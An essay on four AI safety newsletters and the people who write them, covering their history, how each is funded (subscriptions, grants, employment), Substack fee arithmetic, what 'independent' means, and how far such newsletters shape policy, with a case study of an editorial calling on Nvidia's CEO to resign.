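# Independent newsletters on AI safety as a career

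## Four newsletters and the people who write them

An independent newsletter is one that a single writer or small team emails directly to subscribers. Since about 2016, several writers have written newsletters about AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, and about the laws and company decisions that affect it. Four of the better known are Jack Clark's Import AI, Zvi Mowshowitz's Don't Worry About the Vase, Shakeel Hashim's Transformer and Garrison Lovely's Obsolete. All four run on Substack, a platform that hosts newsletters, handles payments and takes a share of subscription revenue. Mowshowitz writes his full-time, Hashim now runs a small newsroom, Lovely fits his newsletter around freelance work and a book, and Clark writes his while holding a senior post at an AI company.

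A newspaper columnist has an editor who sets the length and can reject the piece. The paper also owns the list of readers, so a columnist who leaves has to build a new one, while a newsletter writer keeps the list. A research group's bulletin exists mainly to report the group's own work, and its staff write in the group's name. On Daniel Filan's podcast (2025, *38.4 - Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*), Hashim similarly complained that newsletters from news organisations mostly point readers to the organisation's own articles, which makes them less complete. Forum posts are closer to newsletters, and many people in AI safety write on forums such as LessWrong. But a forum post reaches whoever happens to visit, its visibility depends on other users' votes, and its writer hasn't promised to post again.

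### Import AI

After a degree in English literature and creative writing, Clark became a journalist. He covered data centres and supercomputers for The Register, a British technology site, then joined Bloomberg in 2014, where he kept pressing his editors for stories about AI when few people cared about it. According to a Chinese profile, 凤凰网's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), he told a colleague on 2 August 2016 that he had left Bloomberg to spend some months studying AI, because it was more important than anything else. He joined OpenAI that year, became its policy director, and later co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

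Anthropic made Clark its head of public benefit on 11 March 2026 and put him in charge of a new unit that studies the risks of AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). He still held that title in September, when Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026) interviewed him for American public radio in *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*. Old biographies give his job at Anthropic incorrectly, and his own website still lists him as Head of Policy.

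YesPress' *Jack Clark* is a rather thin source for Import AI's launch in 2016, but the issue numbers fit. Number 476 came out on 12 October 2026, and reaching it would take a little over nine years without missing a week. Each issue covers a handful of papers or articles, giving the method and results of each, followed by a passage headed "Why this matters". Clark sometimes adds a science fiction story he has written. He says the newsletter is meant to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to a large number of people. The typical reader is presumably someone who can follow a table of results but won't get round to reading the paper. The weekly issue is free, and paying subscribers can comment and see some special essays early.

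Most of what Clark adds comes in the "Why this matters" passages. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 476*, began with Humanity's Sixth Sense, a benchmark of 522 questions about things that a picture or video implies without showing, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. People scored 93.1 and the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6. After summarizing the work fairly, Clark granted that the models have an obvious weakness, but he was more interested in how well ordinary language models do on a task that many people thought would need a different sort of system, with its own internal model of physical space.

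Further down he covers TasteVal, a benchmark of how well AI systems design experiments and draw conclusions from them. TasteVal found that the best models' performance had doubled every three months since December 2025 (the true figure could be anything from 1.7 to 5 months), and that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat human experts at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. Clark compares these results with his essay from earlier in the year, which named creativity as a key variable in how soon AI systems could improve themselves and judged that they did not yet show it in a major way. He now thinks it more likely that full self-improvement will become possible in 2027. Readers would not learn about this change of mind from the TasteVal paper, though the forecast comes from a co-founder of Anthropic, whose model came top.

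### Don't Worry About the Vase

Mowshowitz came to AI by an odder route. He spent about ten years playing the card game Magic: The Gathering and writing about it for a living. Magic.gg's *Class of: 2007*, his hall of fame entry, records that he won a professional tournament in Tokyo in 2001. In *Bet on it*, he told the podcaster Patrick McKenzie that he went on to sports betting, a personalised-medicine start-up that failed, the trading firm Jane Street, and a year or so of trading cryptocurrency. He already had a blog for essays on rationality, and from about February 2020 he used it to publish what he was working out about Covid. The posts became weekly, and hundreds of readers told him they relied on them so that they didn't have to think about Covid the rest of the time.

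When he wrote the last of them, he joked that weekly AI posts should take their place, and his readers insisted that he write them. He had worried since about 2007 that AI might wipe out humanity. Number 193 in the series came out on 5 November 2026, so if he published one every week, the first came out in early 2023.

He usually publishes five posts a week, including the long AI round-up. The others may analyze a single model's safety documentation in detail, or cover housing, fertility or games. He expects people to pick and choose what they read. He told McKenzie that the newsletter lets him speak directly to staff at the major AI companies and to people in national security. All posts are free, and Don't Worry About the Vase tells readers that a paid subscription buys them nothing extra. Anyone may reprint a post with credit and a link.

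A round-up's contents list can help readers decide what to read. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists thirty sections, many under recurring titles such as "They Took Our Jobs", and puts two in bold, which Mowshowitz uses to mark what is unusually important. One covers a run of hacks that had cost the cryptocurrency exchange Binance billions of dollars. The other covers Anthropic telling prospective investors that AI might very soon be speeding up its progress dramatically. Readers with time for only two sections may find the bold titles the most useful part of the post.

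Within sections, he mostly quotes other people's posts from the social network X and adds a line or two of his own. In the section on ways AI fails to be useful, he quoted the head of the logistics firm Flexport, who had asked a large European company how it used AI and heard that German works councils prevented it. He then quoted two more posts about how little big firms have adopted AI. Mowshowitz added only sixteen words, saying that the main reason AI does not help people is still that they don't use it, so the question is why. He uses the three posts as evidence on that question, though none of their writers had quite asked it.

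Mowshowitz can also be blunt. He called Anthropic's sentence to investors highly scary. A week earlier, in *AI #192*, Mowshowitz (2026) had called Anthropic "a frustrating company" and complained that Google had announced a model nobody could use. He tries to cover nearly everything and gives his opinion of it, while Clark explains a few things at length.

### Transformer

Hashim was an editor at The Economist and the technology site Protocol before moving into advocacy. He was head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in the movement that supplies much of AI safety's money and staff, and advised several AI safety organisations. For a year he sent a private weekly summary of AI news to hundreds of people in government, universities and nonprofits. He opened it to everyone in 2024, and Transformer's launch post names policymakers as the main audience.

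The newsletter was meant to be complete and quick. Most items got about a sentence and a link, with a little more on the bigger stories. Hashim also wrote some reporting and opinion. He told Filan that he wanted to set down arguments that people in the field take for granted but have never properly written out, such as the case for regulating AI models by the amount of computing power used to train them. He and Lovely co-wrote one early piece about misleading claims by opponents of a Californian AI safety bill.

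Readers paid nothing, because he had support from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that trains and funds reporters who cover AI. Transformer's largest source of money was Coefficient Giving, a foundation that spends heavily on AI safety and was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. The foundation gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

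In 2025 Hashim turned what he called a "(mostly) one-person, once-a-week newsletter" into a publication with a staff. Transformer's relaunch announcement introduced a managing editor, Jasper Jackson, from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism; a reporter, Celia Ford, who has a doctorate in neuroscience; and Jamie Condliffe, who edits opinion pieces by outside writers. Subscribers would get two emails a week, occasionally three, and could find the rest on the website. In February 2026 the team hired a senior policy reporter (Roush, 2026, *Transformer hires Irwin as senior AI policy reporter*). An advertisement for a head of audience later that year listed Hashim as editor-in-chief.

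The weekly briefing still runs, now with three bylines. It opens with a few lines of essential news, followed by an essay on the week's main story, and later quotes recent debates among people in the field. The 4 December 2026 issue, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), used its main essay to compare three bills before Congress. All three would set up a regulator with the power to block dangerous models, and the essay explained how they differ. For instance, only one would require approval before any advanced model is released.

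### Obsolete

Lovely is a freelance journalist in Brooklyn who has written about AI for the New York Times, Nature, Bloomberg and several left-leaning magazines, including Jacobin and The Nation. Before he covered AI, he was best known for a Nation cover story on the consulting firm McKinsey. Obsolete is about the political economy of AI: who is paying for the race to build it, who stands to lose, and what governments and workers can do about it. He writes it for people who find the public argument about AI confusing. His description of the newsletter doesn't give a launch date or mention a charge for reading it.

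Lovely's newsletter, *Obsolete*, has no fixed publishing day or standard format. Its archive has twelve posts between 28 October 2025 and 30 September 2026, with none from mid-December to early April. Three were about his book, also called *Obsolete*, which came out in September 2026, and two sent readers to articles he had written for MIT Technology Review and TIME. The other seven were reporting or analysis, on topics such as OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company and a vote by Google DeepMind's British staff to form a union. The newsletter is a poor way to keep up with AI week by week, but Lovely doesn't intend it for that. He does much of his work elsewhere and uses the newsletter partly to tell people where to find it.

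### What "independent" means

"Independent" can mean that a writer is self-employed, has no editor, takes no money from the companies he covers, or takes none from outside funders. None of the four newsletters clearly meets all four criteria.

| | Self-employed | No editor | No money from companies covered | No outside funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import AI | No | Yes | No: Anthropic employs Clark | Discloses none besides subscribers |
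| Don't Worry About the Vase | Yes | Yes | Unclear: Mowshowitz also works as a consultant | Unclear: readers pay, and he invites larger gifts |
| Transformer | No | No | Yes | No: mainly Coefficient Giving |
| Obsolete | Yes | Yes | Discloses none | No: partly a grant |

Clark's case is the strangest. Forbes put his fortune at $15.5 billion in September 2026, a figure that 凤凰网 repeats, so no editor, grant-maker or subscriber can put real pressure on him. But he presumably owes most of that fortune to his stake in Anthropic, and he writes every week about Anthropic's field, its rivals and its products. Clark (2026) acknowledges the problem in *Import AI 477*, where he introduces the text of a lecture to the International Monetary Fund by describing himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people making it happen.

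Mowshowitz looks the most independent of the four, with two reservations. He takes paid work by the hour and will write a post on commission, but he doesn't publish a list of clients. He is also something of a funder himself. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz (2026) gave thanks that people now trust him to distribute "remarkably large amounts of money" to causes he believes in.

Lovely has no boss, but Obsolete gets part of its money from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. He says he keeps complete editorial independence. Transformer makes the same promise in more detail and refuses advertising and sponsorship.

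Working without an editor is the one kind of independence that readers may not want. Mowshowitz warns that he works too fast to check every fact and often corrects posts after emailing them, so the emailed version may contain errors he has since fixed. Transformer's reporters have editors to catch some of these errors.

Transformer's staff recently used "independent" in another sense. On 23 October, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) announced in *The cyberpocalypse is here — sort of* that the publication was leaving the Tarbell Center to become "our own independent organization". They also asked foundations to get in touch about funding it.

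## The case for reader support, for grants and for an employer

None of the four newsletters is funded by reader payments alone. Grants cover Transformer and part of Obsolete, and Clark has a job at Anthropic. Mowshowitz works for himself and takes subscriptions, but in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) he credited "generous anonymous donors" with letting him write full-time. He didn't say how much they give.

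### Readers

The best argument for reader support is that no one person can fire the writer. Casey Newton, a technology reporter who left a news site to start a newsletter, wrote in *What I learned from a year on Substack* that the newsletter felt more durable than any job he'd had. He would lose it only if thousands of people separately decided to stop paying, whereas a staff reporter can lose a job after one bad quarter for advertising or when a telecoms company buys the publisher. He also felt freer to cover what he thought mattered.

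Timothy B. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI is a good test of this because its readers have funded it. Lee says in *Disclosure Statement* that he has written it full-time since March 2023, with no donors or investors, and that it has supplied more than 90% of his income since the start of 2024. That November, Lee (2024) thanked subscribers in *1,000 true fans* for making it financially viable.

By June 2026 he was less cheerful. Replying to readers' comments on Understanding AI, he said that fewer than 1% of subscribers paid, and that many of those had a discount on the $79 annual price. He said the revenue, under $215,000, had to support two people. Neither earned more than $100,000, and he thought both could make significantly more doing other work. He had started experimenting with advertising, though not from companies he was likely to write about.

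Up to $100,000 is a decent income, but earning it took a very long list of subscribers. One reader put the list at 273,000. Lee corrected several of that reader's other assumptions but did not dispute this number.

A writer who wants to live on reader support needs a long subscriber list. Suppose the writer wants $80,000 a year before tax and keeps $100 a year from each paying reader. That takes 800 paying readers. If 5% of subscribers pay (the paid conversion rate), the writer needs 16,000 subscribers, and at 2% the writer needs 40,000.

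Ruzuku's *Substack Pricing & Fees* (2026) lists the fees as of 20 August. Substack takes 10% of each payment, and the card processor, Stripe, takes 2.9% plus 30 cents, with another 0.7% on renewals. The writer keeps about $86 of a $100 annual subscription, or about $100 a year from a reader who pays $10 a month. Apple takes 15% to 30% of subscriptions bought in Substack's iPhone app.

| Price | Writer keeps, per payer per year | Payers needed for $80,000 | Subscribers needed at 5% | At 2% | At 1% |
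|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 a month | $100 | 800 | 16,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| $100 a year | $86 | 929 | 18,600 | 46,500 | 92,900 |
| $79 a year | $68 | 1,177 | 23,500 | 58,900 | 117,700 |

Writers get some benefit for the fees. Stripe reports that people whose card details Substack has saved are three times as likely to pay for a subscription, although most of them have presumably paid for a newsletter before and would be more likely to pay anyway.

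Lee's conversion rate is well below the 2% in the illustration. A good conversion rate doesn't guarantee a full income either. In *Year One Review*, Rao reported that his newsletter of essays had 12,277 subscribers, of whom 732, or about 6%, paid. They brought in just under $32,000 a year, or about $44 each. He called this a serious part of his income, though not enough to let him give up his other work.

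Mowshowitz asks for money as a gift. On the page describing Don't Worry About the Vase, he begs people not to pay unless they want to give him money and can afford it. The newsletter directory Reletter lists him as having hundreds of paid subscribers. If he netted $100 a year from each, he would make between $20,000 and just under $100,000. He says paid subscriptions also improve his morale and help Substack's ranking system show his work to more people.

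By comparison, he charges $1,000 an hour for consulting, with a two-hour minimum, and $500 for non-commercial projects that he thinks are clearly worthwhile and fun. A commissioned post takes him about three hours if he already knows what he wants to say. Eighty hours at the full rate would bring in as much as the 800 paying readers in the illustration, but he doesn't say how many hours he sells.

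A reader once pointed Lee to a writer who gives everything away and earns a living from consulting and marketing. Lee answered that he wanted to be a full-time journalist, and that consulting would make it hard to stay independent of the companies he covers. Without consulting or donors, he has to give people a reason to pay, which for most newsletters means a paywall. A paywall is awkward for anyone writing about AI safety to change what officials and researchers think, because many of them won't pay to read it.

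### Grants and patrons

Mowshowitz thinks more writers should have funding like his. He argues that people who live from grant to grant plan their work around the next application and drift towards projects that are easy to explain to a committee. He says his own benefactors tell him their opinions but never try to influence his decisions, and that he feels no pressure to justify his work to keep the money. He would like rich people to find individuals with a good record and simply pay them.

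In *Notes on Patronage* (2026), Jenn, who organises meetups with money from a charitable fund, points out that private patrons mostly don't invite applications and that outsiders can't see who they are. Jenn has to report to the fund twice a year and would bet that Mowshowitz doesn't have to do the same. But Jenn still advises beginners to start with a large grantmaker, partly because applying and reporting to one makes them explain what they are doing and why. Jenn also warns that private patrons distort a writer's work in their own ways, which are harder to discuss in public.

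Lovely has used institutional money. Obsolete gets funding from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, though he doesn't say how much. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, also chose him as one of three journalists for a six-month residency starting in January 2025. The residency gave freelancers a stipend to report on subjects of their own choosing, and they kept full editorial control.

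Omidyar Network advertised the residency at $8,000 a month plus $2,000 in total for travel, or $50,000 altogether. It expected residents to publish about one piece a month, talk with its staff once or twice a month, and visit its California office. Applicants needed at least five years of published reporting. Residents were contractors without benefits, and they had to find other income after June. Lovely also had a book to write, though he hasn't said what it paid.

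Hashim supports grants because he thinks the market pays for too little reporting on AI. He told Filan that AI reporters want to cover far more than they have time for, and that many capable people would do good work on the subject if there were money to support them. He blames the shortage mainly on the news industry's finances, though he also thinks AI changes faster than an editor can build a team. Tarbell argues that slow, expensive stories, such as investigations of AI companies and their lobbying, are the most likely to go unwritten while technology desks chase new models and funding deals.

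One commenter on *Notes on Patronage* argued roughly that the market is also evidence of which "important" work matters, so work that few people will pay for may not be worth much. Jenn answered that markets undervalue work when no buyer captures enough of the benefit to pay for it. That answer fits investigative reporting well, because an exposé of a lobbying campaign helps people who never subscribe to the publication that ran it. It fits a weekly summary less well, because the summary saves busy readers time and some of them would pay for that.

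In a review on Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* page, Mowshowitz doubted that AI journalism needs much more investment, since he never has trouble finding more of it to read. But he agreed that journalism in general should be better, and he thought Tarbell could use more money.

At least for Transformer, grants make more financial sense than relying on reader support. In September 2025, Tarbell said Transformer had just over 6,000 subscribers and that it hoped to reach 40,000 with a staff of five. On the illustrative figures above, if 5% of subscribers paid, 6,000 subscribers would bring in $30,000 a year. Even 40,000 would bring in only $200,000, or $40,000 for each of the five staff. Transformer doesn't take advertising, so grants have to make up the difference.

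Nearly all of Tarbell's money comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving. Manifund's database of AI safety grants puts Tarbell's income at $25,993,457 between 2022 and 2026. Coefficient Giving provided 89% of it, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, another 8%. The database relies on public sources, so it may miss private gifts, but only very large ones would lower Coefficient Giving's share much. Leaving Tarbell won't make Transformer less dependent on Coefficient Giving if it then asks the foundation for money directly.

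Tarbell can afford to turn down smaller sums. In September 2026 it returned the $28,650 it had raised through Manifund because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who used to run the failed cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research.

In October Tarbell announced a much bigger plan, to give out $10 million for coverage of AI by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). Existing newsrooms can apply for money to start a reporting team or section, and new media ventures and series can also apply (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). The current round closes on 11 December 2026. The American broadcaster NPR received $250,000 for an investigative team. Newton, who once praised the security of living off readers, now also has a grant of $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, his video show with Kevin Roose.

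A single newsletter writer might count as a "new media venture", but the first two grants went to a national broadcaster and two famous reporters. Tarbell's ordinary reporting grants, which range from $1,000 to $20,000, are more realistic. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*, says that freelancers anywhere in the world can apply and use the money to pay for their own time. But according to a listing by the science-writing organisation CASW, the grants support work in "established outlets", so a newsletter writer could use one to report a magazine article, but probably not to write the newsletter itself.

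Grants can also stop. An independent blogger wrote in Aceso Under Glass' *Please support this blog (with money)* (2024) that her biggest grantmaker no longer existed and that her other funders didn't suit the projects she had planned. She also doubted that any grantmaker would pay her enough to buy her own disability insurance.

### An employer

Clark has never needed Import AI to make a living, so he can spend an issue on a technical result that few people would pay to read about, or finish with a short story, even if it loses him subscribers. He presents the paid tier as an experiment. He planned to write extra analysis for paying readers and release some of it to everyone later. A writer who lived off subscriptions would probably have to offer more than comments and early access to a few essays.

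An academic made the same case more modestly in Programmable Mutter's *Why this is not a paid newsletter*. He writes to reach people outside the university and is happier doing it for free. He quotes a later interview in which Newton, sounding much less pleased with living off readers, recalled a time when reporters could write whatever they wanted and it somehow worked out. Newton complained that now somebody has to want to pay $10 a month or $100 a year for it. The academic doesn't object to paid newsletters, but he has a salary, so he doesn't have to ask whether a post will sell.

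Clark is a poor model because few people co-found an AI company. An ordinary employee of one would probably need permission to publish a weekly newsletter about its rivals, and most employees would have to write in the evenings. A job that is mostly writing, at a think tank or a university, may be better. A commenter on *Notes on Patronage* cited the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Coefficient Giving more or less paid to write for a while.

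### How long each can last

Clark has kept his newsletter going for about ten years, through his move from OpenAI to Anthropic. A weekly issue is a lot to write alongside a senior job, but the amount is fixed.

Mowshowitz's five posts a week leave him much less spare time. He told McKenzie that the work "completely overwhelms every hour of every day", although he was excited to keep doing it. He has considered hiring help or even building a small news operation, but people subscribe for his judgement. Transformer could lose a reporter and still publish on Friday, whereas it's hard to see who could stand in for Mowshowitz during a long illness.

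Lovely's newsletter can go quiet for months because he has other work and few readers can feel cheated. Paid subscriptions make such breaks harder to take. As a reader of Understanding AI complained, writers who charge every month feel they must keep publishing to justify the cost, and may put quantity ahead of quality.

Income from readers tends to fall gradually, which gives a writer time to react. A grant may end on a set date, or when one foundation changes its mind. Mowshowitz's donors could also stop giving, and because he hasn't said how many there are, outsiders can't judge how badly that would hurt him. He would still have income from subscribers and consulting.

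A salaried job is also the only one of these arrangements that usually comes with insurance, paid leave and a pension, so an $80,000 income from subscriptions is worth less than an $80,000 salary. A freelancer in the United States may notice the difference first in the price of health insurance. But staff jobs in journalism aren't safe either. Lee worked at the Washington Post, Vox and Ars Technica before he started Understanding AI, and he says all three have laid people off in recent years.

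AI-written summaries are a newer threat. A reader can now ask a chatbot for the week's AI news and get a decent answer in a minute. This is bad for a digest of one-line items and links, which is how Transformer began. It is less of a problem for original reporting, since somebody still has to persuade an employee to talk. Clark and Mowshowitz are probably somewhere in between. A chatbot can summarize the same papers, but it doesn't have their years of public forecasts for readers to check. Mowshowitz is happy for people to train an AI to write like him, as long as they give him a share of anything it earns.

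### What a newcomer could combine

A newcomer should probably start with a salary, perhaps from a job in research or policy, and write a free newsletter alongside it. The Tarbell Fellowship is the most direct route for someone who wants to be a journalist. Tarbell describes a twelve-month programme with a nine-month placement at a major newsroom. According to I-79 Media's *2026 Tarbell Fellowship for journalists interested in artificial intelligence*, the 2026 stipend was $60,000 to $80,000 for people early in their careers. Tarbell said in 2025 that 42% of those who had finished the full-time fellowship had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. Others were still freelancing, had extended their placements or had left for other work, so a fellow shouldn't count on a staff job at the end. An established newsletter can also lead to a staff job. Jasmine Sun, for example, went from Substack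 to the New York Times.

The newsletter will earn very little at first. If it reaches 2,000 subscribers and 2% of them pay, those 40 people would bring in $4,000 a year. A $10,000 Tarbell grant for one magazine article would raise the total to $14,000, some of which would go on reporting costs. The remaining $66,000 of the $80,000 would have to come from a job or a lot of freelancing.

Asking readers for money probably won't put grantmakers off. The blogger who writes Aceso Under Glass worried that funders would give her less if readers gave her more, so she asked two grantmakers. Both said the typical effect was zero, and one thought that even in an extreme case the reduction would be 20% to 30%. Two is a small sample, and she expected the effect to grow if a blog earned something like $200,000 a year, but few newcomers will earn that much.

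Even Lee relied on several sources of income for a while. Before he started Understanding AI, he spent a year and a half on another newsletter, Full Stack Economics. During those years he sold some of his articles to Slate, and in 2023 the magazine Asterisk paid him about $3,000 for a piece on technology journalism. Residencies such as Omidyar Network's only become possible after several years of published work, and private patrons usually come even later, if at all.

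## Whether the newsletters influence policy and the field

These newsletters may matter because few people make the decisions about AI. A handful of congressional staff may draft a bill, a few dozen researchers may decide what an AI company's safety team works on, and most of the money for AI safety comes from a small number of donors. A writer who reaches those people every week could have more effect than a newspaper with a million readers. Transformer (2026) describes its aim as helping "decision makers" anticipate and steer what AI does. Clark hopes, more broadly, that making technology easier to follow will help keep society stable.

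A sceptic would answer that people who sign up for a weekly email about AI risk mostly worry about AI risk already. An official who reads Mowshowitz may have agreed with him for years, and a senator's aide may quote Transformer to support a bill the senator had already decided to back. In that case, the newsletters would save readers time and give them arguments without changing what anyone does. Claims of influence also tend to come from the writers, who need readers and funders to believe those claims.

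Both sides could be right about who the readers are. They disagree about what those readers would have done without the newsletters, which is much harder to find out.

### How many people read them

Audience size is the easiest evidence of influence to get, but also the weakest. Clark says on his website that 70,000 people read Import AI each week. He doesn't date the number or explain how he counted, and the same page still gives his old job title, so the number may be well out of date. It could also include subscribers who never open the email.

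Transformer had over 11,000 subscribers in April 2026, up from just over 6,000 the previous September, and reported particular growth in Washington. It hoped to pass 20,000 by the end of the year. Some of the growth may have come from its advertising campaigns on LinkedIn, where advertisers can reach officials by targeting employers and job titles. But people who subscribe after seeing an advertisement may not read much of the newsletter.

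The available figures for the other two newsletters are even weaker evidence of influence. Mowshowitz's hundreds of paid subscribers are probably a small part of his audience, since everyone else can read the same posts. Likes on Obsolete's posts give a rough idea of what catches readers' attention. The most popular of Lovely's twelve posts from October 2025 to September 2026 got 131 likes and 82 comments. In it, Lovely argued that Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, had disproved his own case that AI is a bubble. The other eleven posts got between 6 and 26 likes each.

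None of these audiences is big enough to shift public opinion in a large country by itself. If the newsletters have much influence, it has to come from who reads them. If one in fifty of Transformer's 11,000 subscribers worked on AI policy in Washington, that would be 220 people, which is a lot for a subject on which Congress has so few specialists.

### Who reads them

Most of what outsiders know about who reads these newsletters comes from the writers. Mowshowitz says he reaches AI company and national security staff, and Hashim says officials were among his first readers. Both claims are believable, since newsletter writers get replies and can see many subscribers' work addresses. But officials can read a newsletter every week without acting on it.

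Public reactions are better evidence because anyone can check them. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, attacked one of Clark's essays in October 2025, so at least one issue of Import AI had reached the White House.

Journalists read Import AI too. One article that linked to Clark's website quoted him and described him as the AI expert who "first flagged the paper" in his newsletter. The article called him OpenAI's policy director, so it must be several years old, but it shows how the newsletter likely reaches a bigger audience. Clark summarizes a technical paper that few reporters would open, a reporter reads the summary, and the reporter's story reaches people who have never heard of Import AI. The reporter might have found the paper anyway, though probably later.

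It is hard to tell how much of Clark's influence comes from his newsletter and how much from his jobs. He sat on the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the American government, from 2021 to 2024, and has worked with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and with a Washington defence think tank. The International Monetary Fund invited him to lecture this year. Officials would presumably listen to a co-founder of Anthropic even if he had never written a newsletter. But he started Import AI when he was much less well known, and ten years of weekly issues may have helped him get these invitations.

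Similarly, an article by Lovely in TIME probably reaches far more officials than a post on Obsolete, so a politician who has absorbed his argument may never have seen the newsletter.

### The guide for donors

The newsletters' influence on donations should be easier to trace than their influence on opinions, because donations have dates and amounts. Mowshowitz publishes a yearly guide to nonprofits that he thinks deserve money, most of them in AI safety. Manifund now shows his reviews from the November 2025 edition in its database of AI safety grants. On the page for the Tarbell Center, his review appears above those of two people who funded the center. The people who run the database evidently think donors want his opinion, which is a good sign of his standing in the field, but it doesn't show that any donor followed his advice.

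The Tarbell page also shows how easily dates can mislead. The database dates several donations to 18 June 2026, almost seven months after the guide came out. They included $10,000 given on the recommendation of Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and $7,500 from Marcus Abramovitch. Anyone who compared only the dates might credit Mowshowitz with both.

But Hobbhahn had explained his recommendation on 21 September 2025 and Abramovitch his on 20 October, before the guide existed. Hobbhahn said Tarbell's reporters had impressed him when they interviewed him. They had read the research beforehand, asked critical questions and made fewer mistakes than most journalists he had dealt with. Abramovitch had spent about an hour and a half talking to Tarbell's director. He also called Hobbhahn's support a great sign, so the page does show one person's judgement helping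 to direct another's money, though neither person was Mowshowitz.

A bigger donation followed in September 2026, when Jaan Tallinn gave $807,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks a panel of recommenders to assess applicants. Tallinn had supported Tarbell before, so he didn't need a newsletter to learn about it. Mowshowitz has been a recommender for the fund in past rounds, and a recommender's vote could direct more money than a review that thousands of people read.

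Tarbell is a poor test of the guide's influence because Mowshowitz gave it only medium confidence and it already had a very large funder. He is more likely to make a difference to a small organisation that he rates highly and few donors have heard of. Statements from that organisation's donors about how they found it would be much stronger evidence than anything on the Tarbell page.

### OpenAI's restructuring

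OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a company, under the nonprofit's control, that capped investors' returns. Its plan to remove the caps and become a more ordinary business needed the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Lovely followed the dispute closely and gave it its own section on Obsolete's website. On 28 October 2025 he reported that the regulators had agreed to let OpenAI restructure and drop the caps, "with some strings attached".

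His series didn't stop the change. It might have helped bring about the conditions, but many other people were pressing for them. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over the plan, and former employees and a coalition of Californian nonprofits had appealed to the attorneys general. The attorneys general could also demand documents that no reporter would see.

Lovely more plausibly made a modest contribution by helping campaigners and other reporters follow a slow, technical legal fight. Showing that he affected the terms would require finding a filing, letter or condition that relied on something he reported first.

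### The call for Jensen Huang to resign

Transformer's most striking apparent success came in November 2026. On the 9th, its editorial *Jensen Huang should resign* (Hashim, 2026) called for the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers depend on, to step down. Huang resigned three days later. *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (凤凰网, 2026), which relayed accusations about who funds Transformer, placed the two events side by side, and a reader could easily conclude that the editorial caused the resignation.

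Huang had just admitted to an affair. The woman was widely thought to be Alice Huang, a businesswoman who is not related to him and whom American officials suspected of spying for China. Hashim argued that he should go even if she was not a spy. She had until recently been a senior executive at Megaspeed, a customer that had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, and Nvidia's own code of conduct required staff to avoid such conflicts of interest. Hashim also thought Huang had misled investors, the public and perhaps his executives, having told Bloomberg in October that his dealings with her were "completely normal".

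Hashim wasn't confident that he would get his way. He wrote that the board might keep Huang because there was no obvious successor and Nvidia had so much money at stake.

Huang was in serious trouble well before the editorial. According to ABC News' *Timeline of the stunning fall of powerful Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), intelligence about the relationship reached Trump in the autumn of 2025 and again in May 2026. The New York Times reported on 29 October 2026 that American intelligence agencies believed Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing. By 8 November, the day before Hashim wrote, Nvidia had announced an investigation and Huang had apologised to his employees.

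On 9 November, Trump said that the FBI was looking into the affair. The next day Kevin Cramer, a Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, said that Huang had "got to go" (Singh, 2026, *Senior Republican on US Senate banking panel calls on Nvidia CEO Huang*). Cramer might in principle have got the idea from Transformer, but he said he was worried that someone could blackmail the head of a company as sensitive as Nvidia. He didn't mention Megaspeed's purchases or what Huang had told investors, which were Hashim's main points.

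Trump, by contrast, urged Huang to fight for his job in a call on 10 November, according to a New York Times story cited in Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026).

Nvidia at first maintained that Huang would stay while it investigated. Late on 11 November, news organisations reported that he had also had an affair with an executive who reported directly to him. *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that he resigned shortly afterwards. Bloomberg's *‘I’m a Piece of Sh--’* (2026) says he gave in late that night, after weeks of fighting to stay.

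Huang was still in his job two days after the editorial came out, when damaging news broke that wasn't in Hashim's piece. Huang was gone the next day. The second affair explains the timing far better than the editorial does.

Huang would very probably have resigned when he did even if Hashim had written about something else. The board already had an internal investigation, the FBI's interest, a falling share price and angry politicians to think about. A director or a senator's aide may still have read Transformer that week and found it persuasive.

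The board ruled out his return on 17 November, then voted unanimously six days later to reinstate him. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* that the directors said they were now satisfied with his candour, which Hashim had attacked. They also said that input from senior levels of the American government had left them confident that he posed no national security risk.

Huang later told senators that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). This is far better evidence of influence than a sequence of dates, because the board itself acknowledged the government's input and Huang described some of the contacts under oath. The case for Transformer's influence would need something similar, such as a director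 who remembered the editorial coming up in a meeting.

### From a newsletter to the White House

Dean Ball's career is better evidence that a newsletter can lead to power. Ball wrote Hyperdimensional, an AI policy newsletter more sceptical of regulation than Transformer. In April 2025 he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as a senior adviser. He helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, and left in August.

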